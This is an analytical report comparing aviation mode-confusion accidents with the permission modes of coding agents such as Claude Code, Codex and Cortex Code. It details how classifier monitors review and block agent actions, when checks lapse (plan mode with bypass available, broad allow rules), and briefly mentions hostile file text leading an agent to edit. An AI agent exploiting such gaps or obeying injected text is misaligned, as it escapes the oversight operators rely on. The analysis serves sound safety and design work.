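All of these examples come from one coding agent. Codex also has a mode in which a model reviews some actions, but it may not have the same pauses, thresholds or return to automatic review.

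### Which direction is dangerous

A mode change that makes the agent prompt more often usually slows the work, and a job that pauses after the developer has gone home may wait until morning. These delays matter more as people leave agents working for longer. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

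Claude Code avoids this delay in some cases by refusing an action instead of waiting. When an unattended run that cannot show a prompt reaches the block limit, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working, whereas an earlier version ended the run. In ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode, a command to delete a critical directory brings up a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. After three such prompts go unanswered, it refuses further such commands immediately until the operator sends a new message. This change from asking to refusing is also indirect, but it is cautious and does not hold up the rest of the job.

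A change towards less prompting removes a check that the operator may be counting on. Suppose the developer whose session paused after three blocks approves one command, assumes that Claude Code will now ask about everything, and turns to their email. Auto mode has resumed, so when the agent pushes half-finished work to the main branch, the classifier allows it without a prompt, and the developer hears about it from a colleague.

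The classifier still reviews commands at this point, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that it may be a better check than the user's approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode allowed only six commands that a tester had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

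These results suggest that returning to auto mode is not generally more dangerous than staying in Manual. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and the company that sells the classifier ran the comparison. The study also measured whether people recognise dangerous commands, but prompts have other uses. For example, pushing unfinished work to the main branch may be safe but not what the developer wanted. A developer who has just seen three blocked commands may also be paying much closer attention than someone answering their fiftieth prompt.

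Leaving auto mode can also remove a check. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that allows a very broad class of commands, such as every Python script, so that they go to the classifier. It restores those rules when the session leaves auto mode. If an administrator turns off auto mode, a developer who has allowed every Python script will see more prompts for other commands, but Python scripts will run without a prompt or the classifier's review. This may affect many people. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad.

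So the number of prompts is an unreliable guide to which direction of mode change is dangerous. It is more useful to ask which check the operator is relying on and whether it is still there. On flight 1951, the crew relied on the autothrottle to hold the selected speed. When the mode changed, the autothrottle stopped doing so, but the crew thought it was still holding that speed.

### Whether choosing auto mode amounts to consent

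One might object that an operator who chose auto mode has already agreed to the pause and the return, since both are part of how the mode works and Anthropic publishes the rules. Pilots accept something similar when they arm Navigation mode, and nobody would call the later turn uncommanded just because the pilot wasn't pressing a switch when it began.

Auto mode's return differs from the mode change on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. The crew never asked for the landing mode at that height, and they could not have learned from their manuals that a faulty left altimeter might trigger it. A Claude Code user can read about the block limits, and the return restores a mode that had been active earlier. A user who knows the rule and expects the change does not experience mode confusion.

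Auto mode is now the default, so many users did not choose it. According to Anthropic, users receive a notice when their new sessions start defaulting to auto mode. The notice gives them a chance to learn about the change, but they may still not know about the block limits.

An operator who deliberately chose auto mode may no longer want it, or may not expect it, when it comes back after a pause. They chose it before the classifier blocked anything, and three blocks in a row may have changed their mind about how closely to watch the agent. Consent also has more to do with who is responsible than with what someone believes. People can know a rule and fail to use it, like the pilots with inert knowledge of the autothrottle. A developer who once read about the pause could approve a command without remembering that auto mode would come back.

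### Announcements, fresh commands and better triggers

The simplest remedy is to announce every change together with its cause. Claude Code does this when an administrator ends auto mode, with a message that identifies both the change and its source. When auto mode returns after a pause, an equivalent message would be that it has resumed because the operator approved the command. Rodriguez and colleagues' proposed "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent" alerts would announce only the change. A pilot would learn from the alert that the descent had stopped, but would have to get the reason from the existing speed message.

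Knowing the cause of a mode change helps an operator judge whether the change makes sense. "RETARD" was consistent with what the crew of flight 1951 wanted. A message that the autothrottle had entered its landing mode because the aircraft was 8 feet below the ground would have been much harder to reconcile with the correct height on the first officer's display. We can't know whether the crew would have read it in time. An announcement also doesn't help someone who is away from the screen, and operators may stop reading messages that appear too often.

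A stronger remedy is to require a new command from the operator before the agent gets more autonomy. Since version 2.1.247, some of Claude Code's prompts in Manual mode have included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which makes the change an explicit choice. The prompt after a pause could likewise let the operator approve only the one command, or approve it and resume auto mode.

This would add little work, because pauses should be uncommon. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, had included a classifier block since mid-May 2026. A pause needs at least three blocks, so at most about a tenth of Gusto's sessions could have included one. But the extra option might lead some people to stay in Manual by accident and go back to approving prompts without reading them, and Anthropic's study suggests that people review prompts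 badly. Others might choose auto mode by reflex, as they do when approving commands.

Designers can also try to prevent mode changes triggered by faulty sensor readings. From 2006, Boeing fitted new 737s with software that compared the two radio altimeters and allowed the landing mode only if their readings were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software because their autothrottles came from a different manufacturer. In tests, the Dutch Safety Board found that the comparison did not always prevent the landing mode from activating wrongly.

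The corresponding fix for auto mode is to tell the classifier which servers, repositories and services the organisation trusts, so that it blocks fewer legitimate actions. This would reduce unnecessary pauses, but a developer who reached one would still need to know that approving the next command turns auto mode back on.

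## Commands with extra effects, no effect or a refusal

When an operator approves a command after auto mode has paused, the approval also turns auto mode back on. Cockpits and coding agents both have other commands that don't do quite what the operator meant. A command may have an unintended side effect or do different things in different states. The machine may ignore the command. It may also recognise the command but override it, which is an operator authority limit in Leveson's list.

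### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces part of the accident to a side effect of moving the thrust levers.

At five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called Flight Level Change, which flies towards the selected altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

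This gave the pilot less thrust, as intended, but it also switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet above the airport, the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, which was correct for the approach, so a glance at it would have been reassuring. The speed kept falling because the engines were at idle and the autothrottle was no longer controlling it. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too slow and too low, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

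The NTSB included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause, along with the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of the airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interact in Flight Level Change, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. A pilot who noticed the word "HOLD" might therefore still not have known that they now had to control the speed themselves.

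A different side effect could have prevented the crash. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays guidance cues. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. On the 777, if the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to a mode that holds the selected speed. The crew of flight 214 operated the switches, but the two flight directors were never off at the same time, according to slides from the NTSB's board meeting. A pilot who thought the switches only removed cues from the display would have had no reason to make sure both flight directors were off at once, even briefly.

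### Approvals that also choose a mode

An operator using Claude Code can't approve a plan without also choosing whether to check each edit by hand. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, the label for approving without those checks is usually "Yes, and use auto mode". If auto mode is unavailable, the label is "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the operator started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the label is "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session".

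The option to approve a command and switch to auto mode works similarly. Claude Code offers it on prompts for Bash commands in Manual and acceptEdits modes. It leaves the option out when one of the operator's rules forced the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

These are weak examples of unintended side effects because the label describes both effects before the operator chooses, whereas a pilot pulling back the thrust levers of a 777 gets no such description.

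Even so, the label combines approval of one plan with a choice of mode for everything that follows. A developer may have read the plan for the date parser carefully and be happy to approve it without considering whether the classifier should review the agent's work for the rest of the afternoon. The mode stays on after the agent finishes the plan, which is how the developer in the earlier example lost part of a parser.

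The changing label is another risk, because someone who always picks the same place in the list will get auto mode in most sessions but lose both the classifier and the prompts in a session with bypass permissions enabled. This is presumably why Anthropic put the words in capitals. Another setting adds an option at the top of the list that approves the plan and clears the planning context, the material the agent has accumulated while planning. Clearing it could plausibly remove a restriction the developer is relying on, because the classifier enforces an instruction such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that such a restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

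### Rules that auto mode suspends

Entering auto mode suspends broad allow rules, which is harder to see because the status bar shows only "auto mode on". A developer who has allowed every Python script may switch modes, probably to be interrupted less, and find that the classifier blocks a script that ran freely before.

Claude Code also suspends rules that allow all shell commands, a package manager's run commands, or the launching of other agents. It keeps narrow rules, such as one allowing exactly `npm test`. An agent can do almost anything from a Python script, so if the broad rules stayed in force, some of the most dangerous actions would bypass the classifier. The developer loses a permission they wrote, but the session becomes safer, whereas the side effect on flight 214 removed a protection.

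The change can still mislead a developer about why a command failed. A developer who knows the rule exists may conclude that the rule contains a typo or that the classifier is malfunctioning, and spend time trying to fix something that isn't broken.

### The vertical-speed wheel

Some user actions have no extra effect but can lead to different behaviours depending on the device's mode. Feary (2007), in *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*, calls these moded inputs. The remote control whose mute button works only in TV mode comes close, but in other modes the button does nothing rather than something different.

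Miller and Potts give a cockpit example from the flight guidance system described at the start of this report. The same wheel on the control panel does four things:

| State of the system | What turning the wheel does |
|---|---|
| Pitch mode active | Changes the desired pitch angle |
| Vertical Speed mode active | Changes the desired rate of climb or descent |
| Altitude Hold active | Cancels Altitude Hold and activates Pitch mode |
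| Guidance display off | Nothing |

Suppose a pilot believes that Vertical Speed is active and turns the wheel slightly to adjust the climb. If Altitude Hold is active instead, the turn is a mode error that also changes the mode, and the aircraft stops holding its altitude.

Sharing the wheel between modes saves space in a crowded cockpit, and a pilot who turns it in Altitude Hold may well want to leave that altitude, so Miller and Potts don't conclude that it is badly designed. They describe a switch with a similar problem. When the autopilot is off and the aircraft is not flying too fast, the switch turns off the whole guidance display, including the names of the modes. When the autopilot is on, the switch removes the cues but leaves the names, because US regulations require the display to show them. If the switch always did the same thing, it would either risk hiding information the pilot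 needs or never turn the whole display off.

Feary, a researcher at NASA, tested whether features like these make a device harder to use. Software first counted the moded inputs, ignored inputs and three other kinds of troublesome feature involved in each task. Eighteen pilots then worked with prototypes of a remote control and an autopilot. On the autopilot, the count was strongly correlated with how hard the pilots found it to predict what would happen next (a rank correlation of 0.95), but only weakly with whether they completed their tasks (0.53).

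This suggests that people can often get a job done with a device they can't predict, so their success doesn't prove they understand it. But the first correlation is based on only four questions, and the count weighted all five features equally. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from controls whose meaning changes.

### Shift+Tab

Shift+Tab in Claude Code is a moded input. It normally moves the session to the next permission mode, but while the prompt to approve a plan is open, it has the more serious effect of approving the plan. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first.

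Suppose a developer reads the plan for the date parser and decides to fix the bug by hand. They press Shift+Tab to leave plan mode, as they have done many times before, but this time the key approves the plan they have just rejected, and the agent starts editing. Both actions end plan mode, but approving the plan also authorises the agent to carry it out.

A developer who knows both meanings of Shift+Tab can still make this mistake if they get tired of waiting for the plan and press the key just as the prompt appears. A hint on the prompt would not help, because they would press the key before reading it. They can interrupt the agent and undo its edits, so the damage will often be small, but a command the agent has already run may be harder to reverse.

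The key can also surprise people when no prompt is open. One press normally switches from plan mode to auto mode. If the operator started the session with bypassPermissions enabled, the same press switches to that mode instead. Someone who presses the key once out of habit, without checking the status bar, will then be working with almost no checks instead of the classifier.

The cases in this section so far differ in what the operator could have learned before acting. An operator can read a combined approval on the screen before choosing it, but has to learn from the documentation, a hint or experience that Shift+Tab approves plans. This makes the key more like the wheel or the thrust levers, and a stronger candidate for confusion than the combined approval.

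### Settings that Claude Code ignores

*Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) defines an ignored input as one that does not change the system's state. Which inputs qualify depends on what counts as the state. Miller and Potts, who looked only for changes of mode, found seven ignored inputs in their flight guidance system. Most people would call one of them, turning the wheel with the guidance display off, ignored. But the list also includes turning the wheel in Pitch mode, which changes the desired pitch angle. Pilots are more likely to be confused when an input does nothing they wanted, whether or not it changes the mode.

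Feary notes that accident reports rarely identify ignored inputs as a contributing factor, although controlled studies have found that such inputs confuse people. Ignored inputs may cause harm indirectly, by giving the operator a false belief about the machine.

In Claude Code, the ignored input can be a line in a settings file. A developer can choose the starting mode in a personal settings file, which applies to all their projects. A project can have its own settings file, stored in the repository, so everyone who downloads the project gets it. When both files choose a mode, the project's choice normally wins. But Claude Code does not accept every choice from a project:

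| Mode the project requests | Where the session runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| plan | Terminal | The session starts in plan mode |
| plan | VS Code extension | The extension ignores the project's request and uses its own settings |
| auto | Terminal | Claude Code ignores the request and uses the built-in default |
| bypassPermissions | Terminal | Claude Code ignores the request and starts in Manual |
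| bypassPermissions or dontAsk | Cloud | Claude Code ignores the request and uses the mode shown in the menu |

Anthropic says the rule for cloud sessions is meant to stop a repository's settings from starting a session with permission checks bypassed. The same reasoning presumably applies on a developer's own machine. Anyone can publish a repository, and someone who downloads one to see whether it is safe has not agreed to let an agent work there with fewer checks. If a stranger's file could set the mode, it could remove those checks before the developer types anything.

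This is a strong reason to refuse the request, but it doesn't justify refusing without telling the user. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice describes a user who requests auto mode but whose session starts in Manual with no error. The likely cause is that the request is in a project's file. Without an error message, the user may waste time checking the setting for spelling mistakes.

A message would not weaken the protection, and it could help, since a developer would probably want to know that an unfamiliar repository had tried to turn off permission checks. The wording "this project requests auto mode" could sound like a recommendation, which a malicious author could exploit, so Claude Code could word the message as a warning. People who open the same project every day might stop reading it, but showing it once per project would largely solve that.

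Claude Code already tells the operator when it ignores some other requests. For example, a background session shows a notice if it ignored a request to bypass permissions because the operator never accepted that mode's warning. An environment variable turns off the last prompts before dangerous deletions, and Claude Code prints a notice at startup if the variable has no effect in that session. The lack of a notice about project settings is therefore a choice rather than a technical limitation.

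The security argument also doesn't cover every row of the table. A team may set plan mode for a project so that everyone sees a plan before an agent edits the code. Developers using the terminal will start in plan mode, but those using the VS Code extension may start in auto mode. The ignored setting would have increased oversight. The same is true when dontAsk is ignored in the cloud, since it is one of the most restrictive modes.

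### When an ignored request takes effect anyway

A session may still run in auto mode when Claude Code ignores a project's request for it. Suppose a developer has chosen Manual in their personal settings because they prefer to approve each action, and then downloads a project whose settings request auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores both settings and uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode.

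If the program works as documented, the session starts in auto mode. The developer gets the mode the project requested instead of the one they chose, even though the project's request officially failed. If the project had requested bypassPermissions, a more extreme mode, the same developer would have started in Manual.

This may be an unintended result of Anthropic changing the built-in default. While that default was Manual, falling back to it was cautious. After the change, the same fallback had the opposite effect, although it would still lead to Manual in some cases, such as organisations with the health-privacy configuration. This conclusion comes from reading the rules together, not from testing the program, so a developer who depends on Manual should check the status bar or select the mode on the command line when starting Claude Code, which overrides every settings file.

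### A landing at Bilbao

Spain's civil aviation accident investigation commission (CIAIAC) examined a case of an operator authority limit in *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006).

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia Airbus A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao in gusty winds. On this aircraft, pilots steer with sidesticks, and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls if it is too large. Seconds before touchdown, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to raise the nose and slow the descent, but the computers kept the nose down. The aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, and its nose gear collapsed. Twenty-five people were injured, one of them seriously,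 and the aircraft would have cost too much to repair.

The wing was not close to stalling. With the flaps set for landing, the protection was supposed to start at 12 degrees, and the actual angle never went above 10. But the software compared the threshold with a predicted angle:

predicted angle = actual angle + (rate of change × *f*)

The factor *f* rose from 0 to 1 as the pilots' combined input increased from 5 to 10 degrees of nose-up sidestick. For example, with *f* at 1, an angle of 9 degrees increasing by 4 degrees per second counted as 13 degrees, enough to activate the protection. A gust was raising the angle quickly, and the computers added the two pilots' inputs together. CIAIAC concluded that the protection would probably not have activated if the pilots had not both pulled at once.

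A pilot had to push the sidestick forward, past neutral, to turn the protection off. That makes sense when recovering from a steep climb, but is the opposite of what a pilot would do just above a runway. Airbus's simulations showed that the aircraft had behaved as designed. The company removed the prediction from the software and made the protection easier to cancel below 200 feet.

CIAIAC attributes the accident to a combination of gusts and pilot inputs that the designers had not considered. It does not establish what the pilots believed about the protection, so the accident is good evidence that an authority limit can do harm, but not that the limit confused anyone. Removing the limit altogether would still have been a mistake, because it is meant to prevent stalls like the one that destroyed Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

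### Blocks that the operator cannot talk away

Auto mode limits what an operator can authorise by typing. When the classifier blocks an action, the operator can often clear the block by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but Anthropic says the operator has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks cannot be cleared by typing, and the operator has to leave auto mode and answer a permission prompt to get past them.

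Restrictions are much easier to state than approvals. "Don't push" is enough to make the classifier block a push it would otherwise have allowed. This difference makes sense, because misreading an approval could destroy the developer's work, which is worse than the delay that usually comes from misreading a restriction.

The operator keeps more authority here than the pilots had at Bilbao. The classifier does not accept a sentence as permission, but the operator can switch modes and approve the exact command. They also usually have time to work out how. A blocked force push leaves the repository unchanged, while an aircraft that doesn't raise its nose continues towards the ground. The delay would matter more to a developer trying to restore a failed service.

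People may be confused because they are talking to one model while another makes the decision. A developer types "yes, go ahead", the agent tries again, and the classifier blocks it again. The developer has no obvious way to tell whether they need to be more specific or whether no wording would work. In most sessions, the only reason the agent receives for a block is the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which doesn't explain what the developer should do next.

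### Separating the controls and explaining the refusals

Designers could separate the approval of a plan from the choice of a mode, but the session still has to enter some mode when the work begins. If Claude Code returned to the mode used before plan mode, the side effect would no longer be labelled, and it would be hidden from a developer who had forgotten that mode. Asking separate questions about the plan and the mode would avoid this but require another key press. Claude Code could instead offer auto mode, labelled as applying to this plan only, and return to Manual afterwards. That would add an indirect mode change when the agent finished, although a developer who missed it would get extra prompts.

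There is a stronger case for giving Shift+Tab a single meaning. The vertical-speed wheel has several meanings partly because a cockpit panel has little room, but a keyboard has plenty of other keys. At the plan prompt, it would be better for Shift+Tab to leave plan mode without approving anything, as it does when no prompt is open. Disabling it there would make it an ignored input, and the developer might wonder why the mode hadn't changed.

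After the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for both simpler automation and better training, and said that either could reduce this type of error. Training is harder to arrange for coding agents, because users can start work without reading the manual and the rules may change within weeks. Refusal messages would have to provide some of the missing instruction. For instance, when the classifier blocks an action that the operator cannot authorise by message, Claude Code could display an instruction to switch to Manual and answer the prompt there.

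When Claude Code ignores a project's setting for auto mode, it should display a message that names the file, the mode set there and the mode now in force. But a developer who had chosen Manual would still have to notice the message and switch back. Claude Code could prevent this by using the developer's personal setting whenever it ignores the project's.

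## Mode names that do not match what the mode does

Even when a session is in the mode the operator chose, the name of that mode can mislead them. Suppose a developer complains that an agent edited a file in plan mode. The complaint could be about any of three faults:

- **Ambiguous name or display.** The words "plan mode on" appear both when the software blocks edits and when it doesn't, so the developer can't tell which applies.
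- **Inconsistent behaviour.** Plan mode blocks edits in one interface but not in another, so a lesson the developer learned in one is wrong in the other.
- **Inaccurate documentation.** The manual says that plan mode blocks edits, but the program lets them through.

These faults need different fixes, because a clearer label would not make the two interfaces behave alike, and correcting the manual would not help someone who never reads it.

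### Air Inter flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 from Lyon hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, although the approach called for about 800.

The crew could set a descent rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, or a descent angle in degrees in flight path angle mode. The same knob and display window served both modes. During the flight, the captain had mentioned a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The window would have shown this as "-3.3" in flight path angle mode, while "-33" in vertical speed mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

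The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. The button for changing modes was some distance from the knob, so a pilot in a hurry could set a number and start the descent without changing the mode. An identical button right beside the knob switched an altitude display to metres.

The Commission could not determine for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered two explanations "quite probable". The crew may have believed that flight path angle mode was active, because they forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button. Or they may have meant to stay in vertical speed mode, but entered 33 because they had discussed the number 3.3. The Commission thought a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not rule it out. *Airbus A320-111*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that the investigators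 thought a mistaken selection "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's own wording.

This was mode confusion if the crew believed that flight path angle mode was active, but not if they knew that vertical speed mode was active and entered the wrong number. The display made both mistakes equally hard to spot. Larger letters for the mode would mainly have helped in the first case. Later versions of the display show "-3300" in vertical speed mode, which helps in both cases because a crew is unlikely to mistake 3300 for 3.3.

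The display was at most one of several causes. The Commission says only that the design of the controls could have contributed. The crew had changed their approach late, which suddenly increased their workload, and they checked each other's actions poorly. Neither had much experience on the A320 (162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot), and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

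An inconsistency in the A320's displays also made the error harder to catch. Pilots learned to check every selection on the main flight display, which showed the heading, altitude and speed they had selected but not the vertical speed or descent angle.

### Inconsistent messages and outdated manuals

Behaviour can be inconsistent even when every word on the display is clear. Of the two speed messages described earlier, "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to act and "REDUCE DRAG" does not. Even a pilot who had read a clear explanation of both in a manual would still have to remember which one to act on. Rodriguez and colleagues call a system fully consistent if similar tasks require similar or identical actions. They found this problem by drawing a diagram of the pilot's steps, in which the branches for flying too fast and too slowly did not match.

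They also compared the pilot's guide for their partly invented system with its specification and found different conditions for moving from the cruise phase to early descent. A pilot who had memorized the guide would therefore have been wrong about when the phase changed.

Coding agents change much faster than aircraft, so instructions for them go out of date quickly. For example, FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes*, a lesson for new users of Codex, teaches that Codex starts in a mode called Suggest and asks before every edit. The lesson may describe an earlier version. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, the recommended setting for a version-controlled folder lets Codex edit files in the workspace without asking. A student who relied on the lesson might wait for a prompt while Codex was already changing the files.

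Other outdated instructions fail more obviously. In June, OpenAI's documentation said that scripts using the old `--full-auto` option would still work but produce a warning. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on an independent blog, reports that Codex had removed the option by the end of August, so scripts that used it would fail. This is inconvenient, but the operator learns that the instructions are wrong.

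### Plan mode without enforced blocks

In an interactive terminal session where bypassPermissions is available, Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's usual block on edits. The model is still instructed to plan without editing. But Anthropic says that if the model tries to edit a file or run a shell command anyway, the action runs without a prompt, and that the classifier doesn't review planning commands either. The operator's rules for asking or refusing still apply, and Claude Code still asks before deleting critical directories.

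An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation defines bypassPermissions as "available" when it is in the cycle of modes that the operator steps through with Shift+Tab. The Claude Code startup option `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` adds the mode to this cycle without making it active.

Suppose a developer starts a session with this option in case they need it later. They switch to plan mode and ask for a plan to fix the date parser. The agent swaps two fields to test its theory about the bug, and Claude Code lets the edit through. The developer has never used bypassPermissions, and the status bar shows "plan mode on".

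In this session, plan mode enforces fewer checks than Manual, which would have prompted the user about the edit, or acceptEdits, which would have prompted the user before running the tests. According to the earlier documentation, Claude Code automatically approves writes to protected paths, such as the `.git` folder and shell configuration files, only in bypassPermissions mode and in plan mode with bypassPermissions available.

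The model will probably follow the instruction not to edit most of the time. But a developer may have chosen plan mode because they don't yet trust the code. If a file contains hostile text that leads the agent to make a change, an instruction is much weaker protection than an enforced block.

Plan mode's blocks still apply in the VS Code extension's chat panel, even when the operator could switch to bypassPermissions there. A developer who sees plan mode block an edit in VS Code could reasonably expect the same in the terminal. The display is ambiguous and the behaviour is inconsistent between the two, although Anthropic's documentation describes the exception.

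### acceptEdits, dontAsk and default

The acceptEdits mode allows more than its name describes. Besides edits, it allows seven file commands (`mkdir`, `touch`, `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed`), which can create, move, overwrite and delete files in the working folder and any folders the operator has added.

The difference between deleting a file and editing it matters when the developer wants to check or undo the change, even if one could argue that a deletion is just a large edit. Anthropic suggests `git diff` as one way to check changes. It shows changes to files that the version-control system Git is tracking. If the agent deletes a file of test data that Git never tracked, `git diff` does not show the deletion, and Git has no copy to restore.

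According to Anthropic's description, auto mode would send the same `rm` command to the classifier, which by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The classifier can make mistakes, but acceptEdits would not check the deletion. Someone who chose acceptEdits because it sounded more cautious than auto would have less protection in this case.

A developer tired of prompts might read "dontAsk" as "just do it", but in Claude Code the mode refuses any action that would have needed a prompt. It also stops the agent from using its tool for asking the operator questions. The name is literally accurate, but operators can't tell from it whether the mode allows or refuses actions that would otherwise need a prompt.

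Codex has an approval policy called `never`, which also turns off prompts but lets the sandbox determine which actions are allowed. If the sandbox allows writes to the workspace, Codex edits files there without asking. A developer who expects `dontAsk` to allow everything will soon see the agent fail to make its first edit. The opposite mistake is worse, because someone who has learned from Claude Code that not asking means refusing could set Codex to `never` and find that it has changed their files.

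The configuration value `default` became misleading when Anthropic made auto mode the usual starting mode, because the value still means Manual. A developer with `"defaultMode": "default"` in their personal settings will usually start in Manual. If they delete the line because it looks redundant, their next session will probably start in auto mode.

Anthropic has partly fixed this problem. Since version 2.1.200, the terminal program has displayed the name Manual, and operators can write `manual` instead of `default` in their settings. The software kit for building on Claude Code still uses `default`. The old name is accurate there because unattended runs start in Manual. Removing it could also break existing programs.

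Anthropic's documentation calls Manual mode "the mode that reviews every action", although some file reads and commands need no approval. Elsewhere it says, more accurately, that Manual asks before "most actions" that edit files, run commands or use the network.

### "Plan" and "auto" in other products

Operators who use several coding agents can also assume that a mode name means the same thing in each product. In Claude Code, planning is a permission mode. The OpenAI manual for Codex lists the `/plan` command under workflows and read-only access under approvals and sandboxing, which suggests that planning in Codex is a way of working rather than a permission setting. With read-only access, which OpenAI recommends for planning, Codex can still ask to make an edit under the usual approval policy, while in Claude Code's plan mode the operator normally has to approve the plan first.

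"Auto" also means different things in Codex and Claude Code. In Codex's Auto preset, the agent works freely in the workspace but asks the operator before using the network. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews network commands. Codex's closest equivalent to that mode is Auto-review, which also uses a reviewing model.

Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, has two modes, Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. The table below uses documentation from November 2026 for Claude Code, June 2026 for Codex and May 2026 for Cortex Code. It leaves out rules added by the operator and special treatment of particular files or tools.

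| Product and setting | Edit in the workspace | Ordinary command, such as a test | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan, usual case | Blocked until plan approval | Classifier reviews it, or operator decides | Classifier reviews it, or operator decides |
| Claude Code, plan, terminal with bypassPermissions available | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Codex, read-only, approval on request | Asks | Asks | Asks |
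| Codex, read-only, never ask | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Claude Code, auto | Runs | Classifier reviews it | Classifier reviews it |
| Codex, Auto preset | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Codex, Auto-review | Runs | Runs | Reviewing model decides |
| Cortex Code, Default Approvals | Runs for most files | Asks | Depends on a list of web addresses |
| Cortex Code, Bypass Approvals | Runs | Runs | Runs |

"Default" also means different things in different agents. In Claude Code's configuration, it refers to a mode that asks before edits, while Cortex Code's Default Approvals mode allows most edits without asking.

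Codex has had several names for what appear to be the same settings. In April 2026, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's Default mode "requires frequent human approval". In June, OpenAI's documentation called the usual settings the Auto preset. By September, OpenAI was calling a mode with the same settings "Ask for approval".

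Codex acts automatically inside the workspace and asks for approval before acting outside it. The names "Auto" and "Ask for approval" sound like opposites, but each describes half of this behavior. An operator who had seen only one of the names could easily misjudge the other half.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, users tried to match one product's modes to another's. The original poster wanted Codex to ask before changing code and compared this to having auto mode on or off in Claude Code. One reply suggested using plans. A later post asked for an equivalent of "accept edits on" and pointed out that plan mode is separate. A single thread doesn't show how common such questions are, but these users couldn't settle theirs from the similar mode names alone.

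The names of the most permissive modes can overstate what those modes do. Snowflake warns that Bypass Approvals turns off approval for "every tool call", then lists some tools that always prompt, including those that read the clipboard or run code in a browser. Taking the name literally is a fairly safe mistake, because an operator who expects no checks has reason to be careful. However, an unexpected prompt could still hold up a job left to run overnight.

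Cortex Code's control is more misleading about where the mode applies. Operators choose the mode beside one chat's text box, but the choice applies to the whole machine. A developer could bypass approvals for a repetitive job in a test project, then open a new chat to work on a production database, and approvals would still be bypassed.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Anthropic could point out that its documentation states the exception for plan mode clearly and more than once. An operator also has to make bypassPermissions available when starting the session, either in their settings or with a command-line option that names the mode or includes the word "dangerously". Before first using the mode, they must accept a warning that they are responsible for actions taken without permission checks. An operator who has done all this has less reason to complain when a check is missing.

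This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's documentation is wrong, but it doesn't show that operators expect plan mode to behave this way. An operator can accept a warning about bypassPermissions without realising that bypassPermissions also affects plan mode. Claude Code saves their acceptance, so later sessions don't show the warning. If their settings make bypassPermissions available in every session, they may not have thought about it for months.

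Air Inter's pilots had far more instruction than most users of coding agents get. The Commission of Investigation judged the airline's A320 training to be among the best in the world, with 55 hours of courses on the aircraft's systems and 76 hours in simulators. It also found weaknesses, including too little practice of the type of approach the crew were flying. Still, the Commission thought it quite probable that the crew, who had completed this training, had either mistaken the mode or entered the wrong number.

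This is a good reason not to treat an accurate manual as evidence of what operators understand. It doesn't prove that disclosure fails, because nobody knows for certain what the crew believed, and many other crews presumably used the same controls correctly. A better test of operators' understanding would be to show them a terminal session in plan mode, tell them that bypassPermissions is available, and ask what will happen if the agent tries to edit a file.

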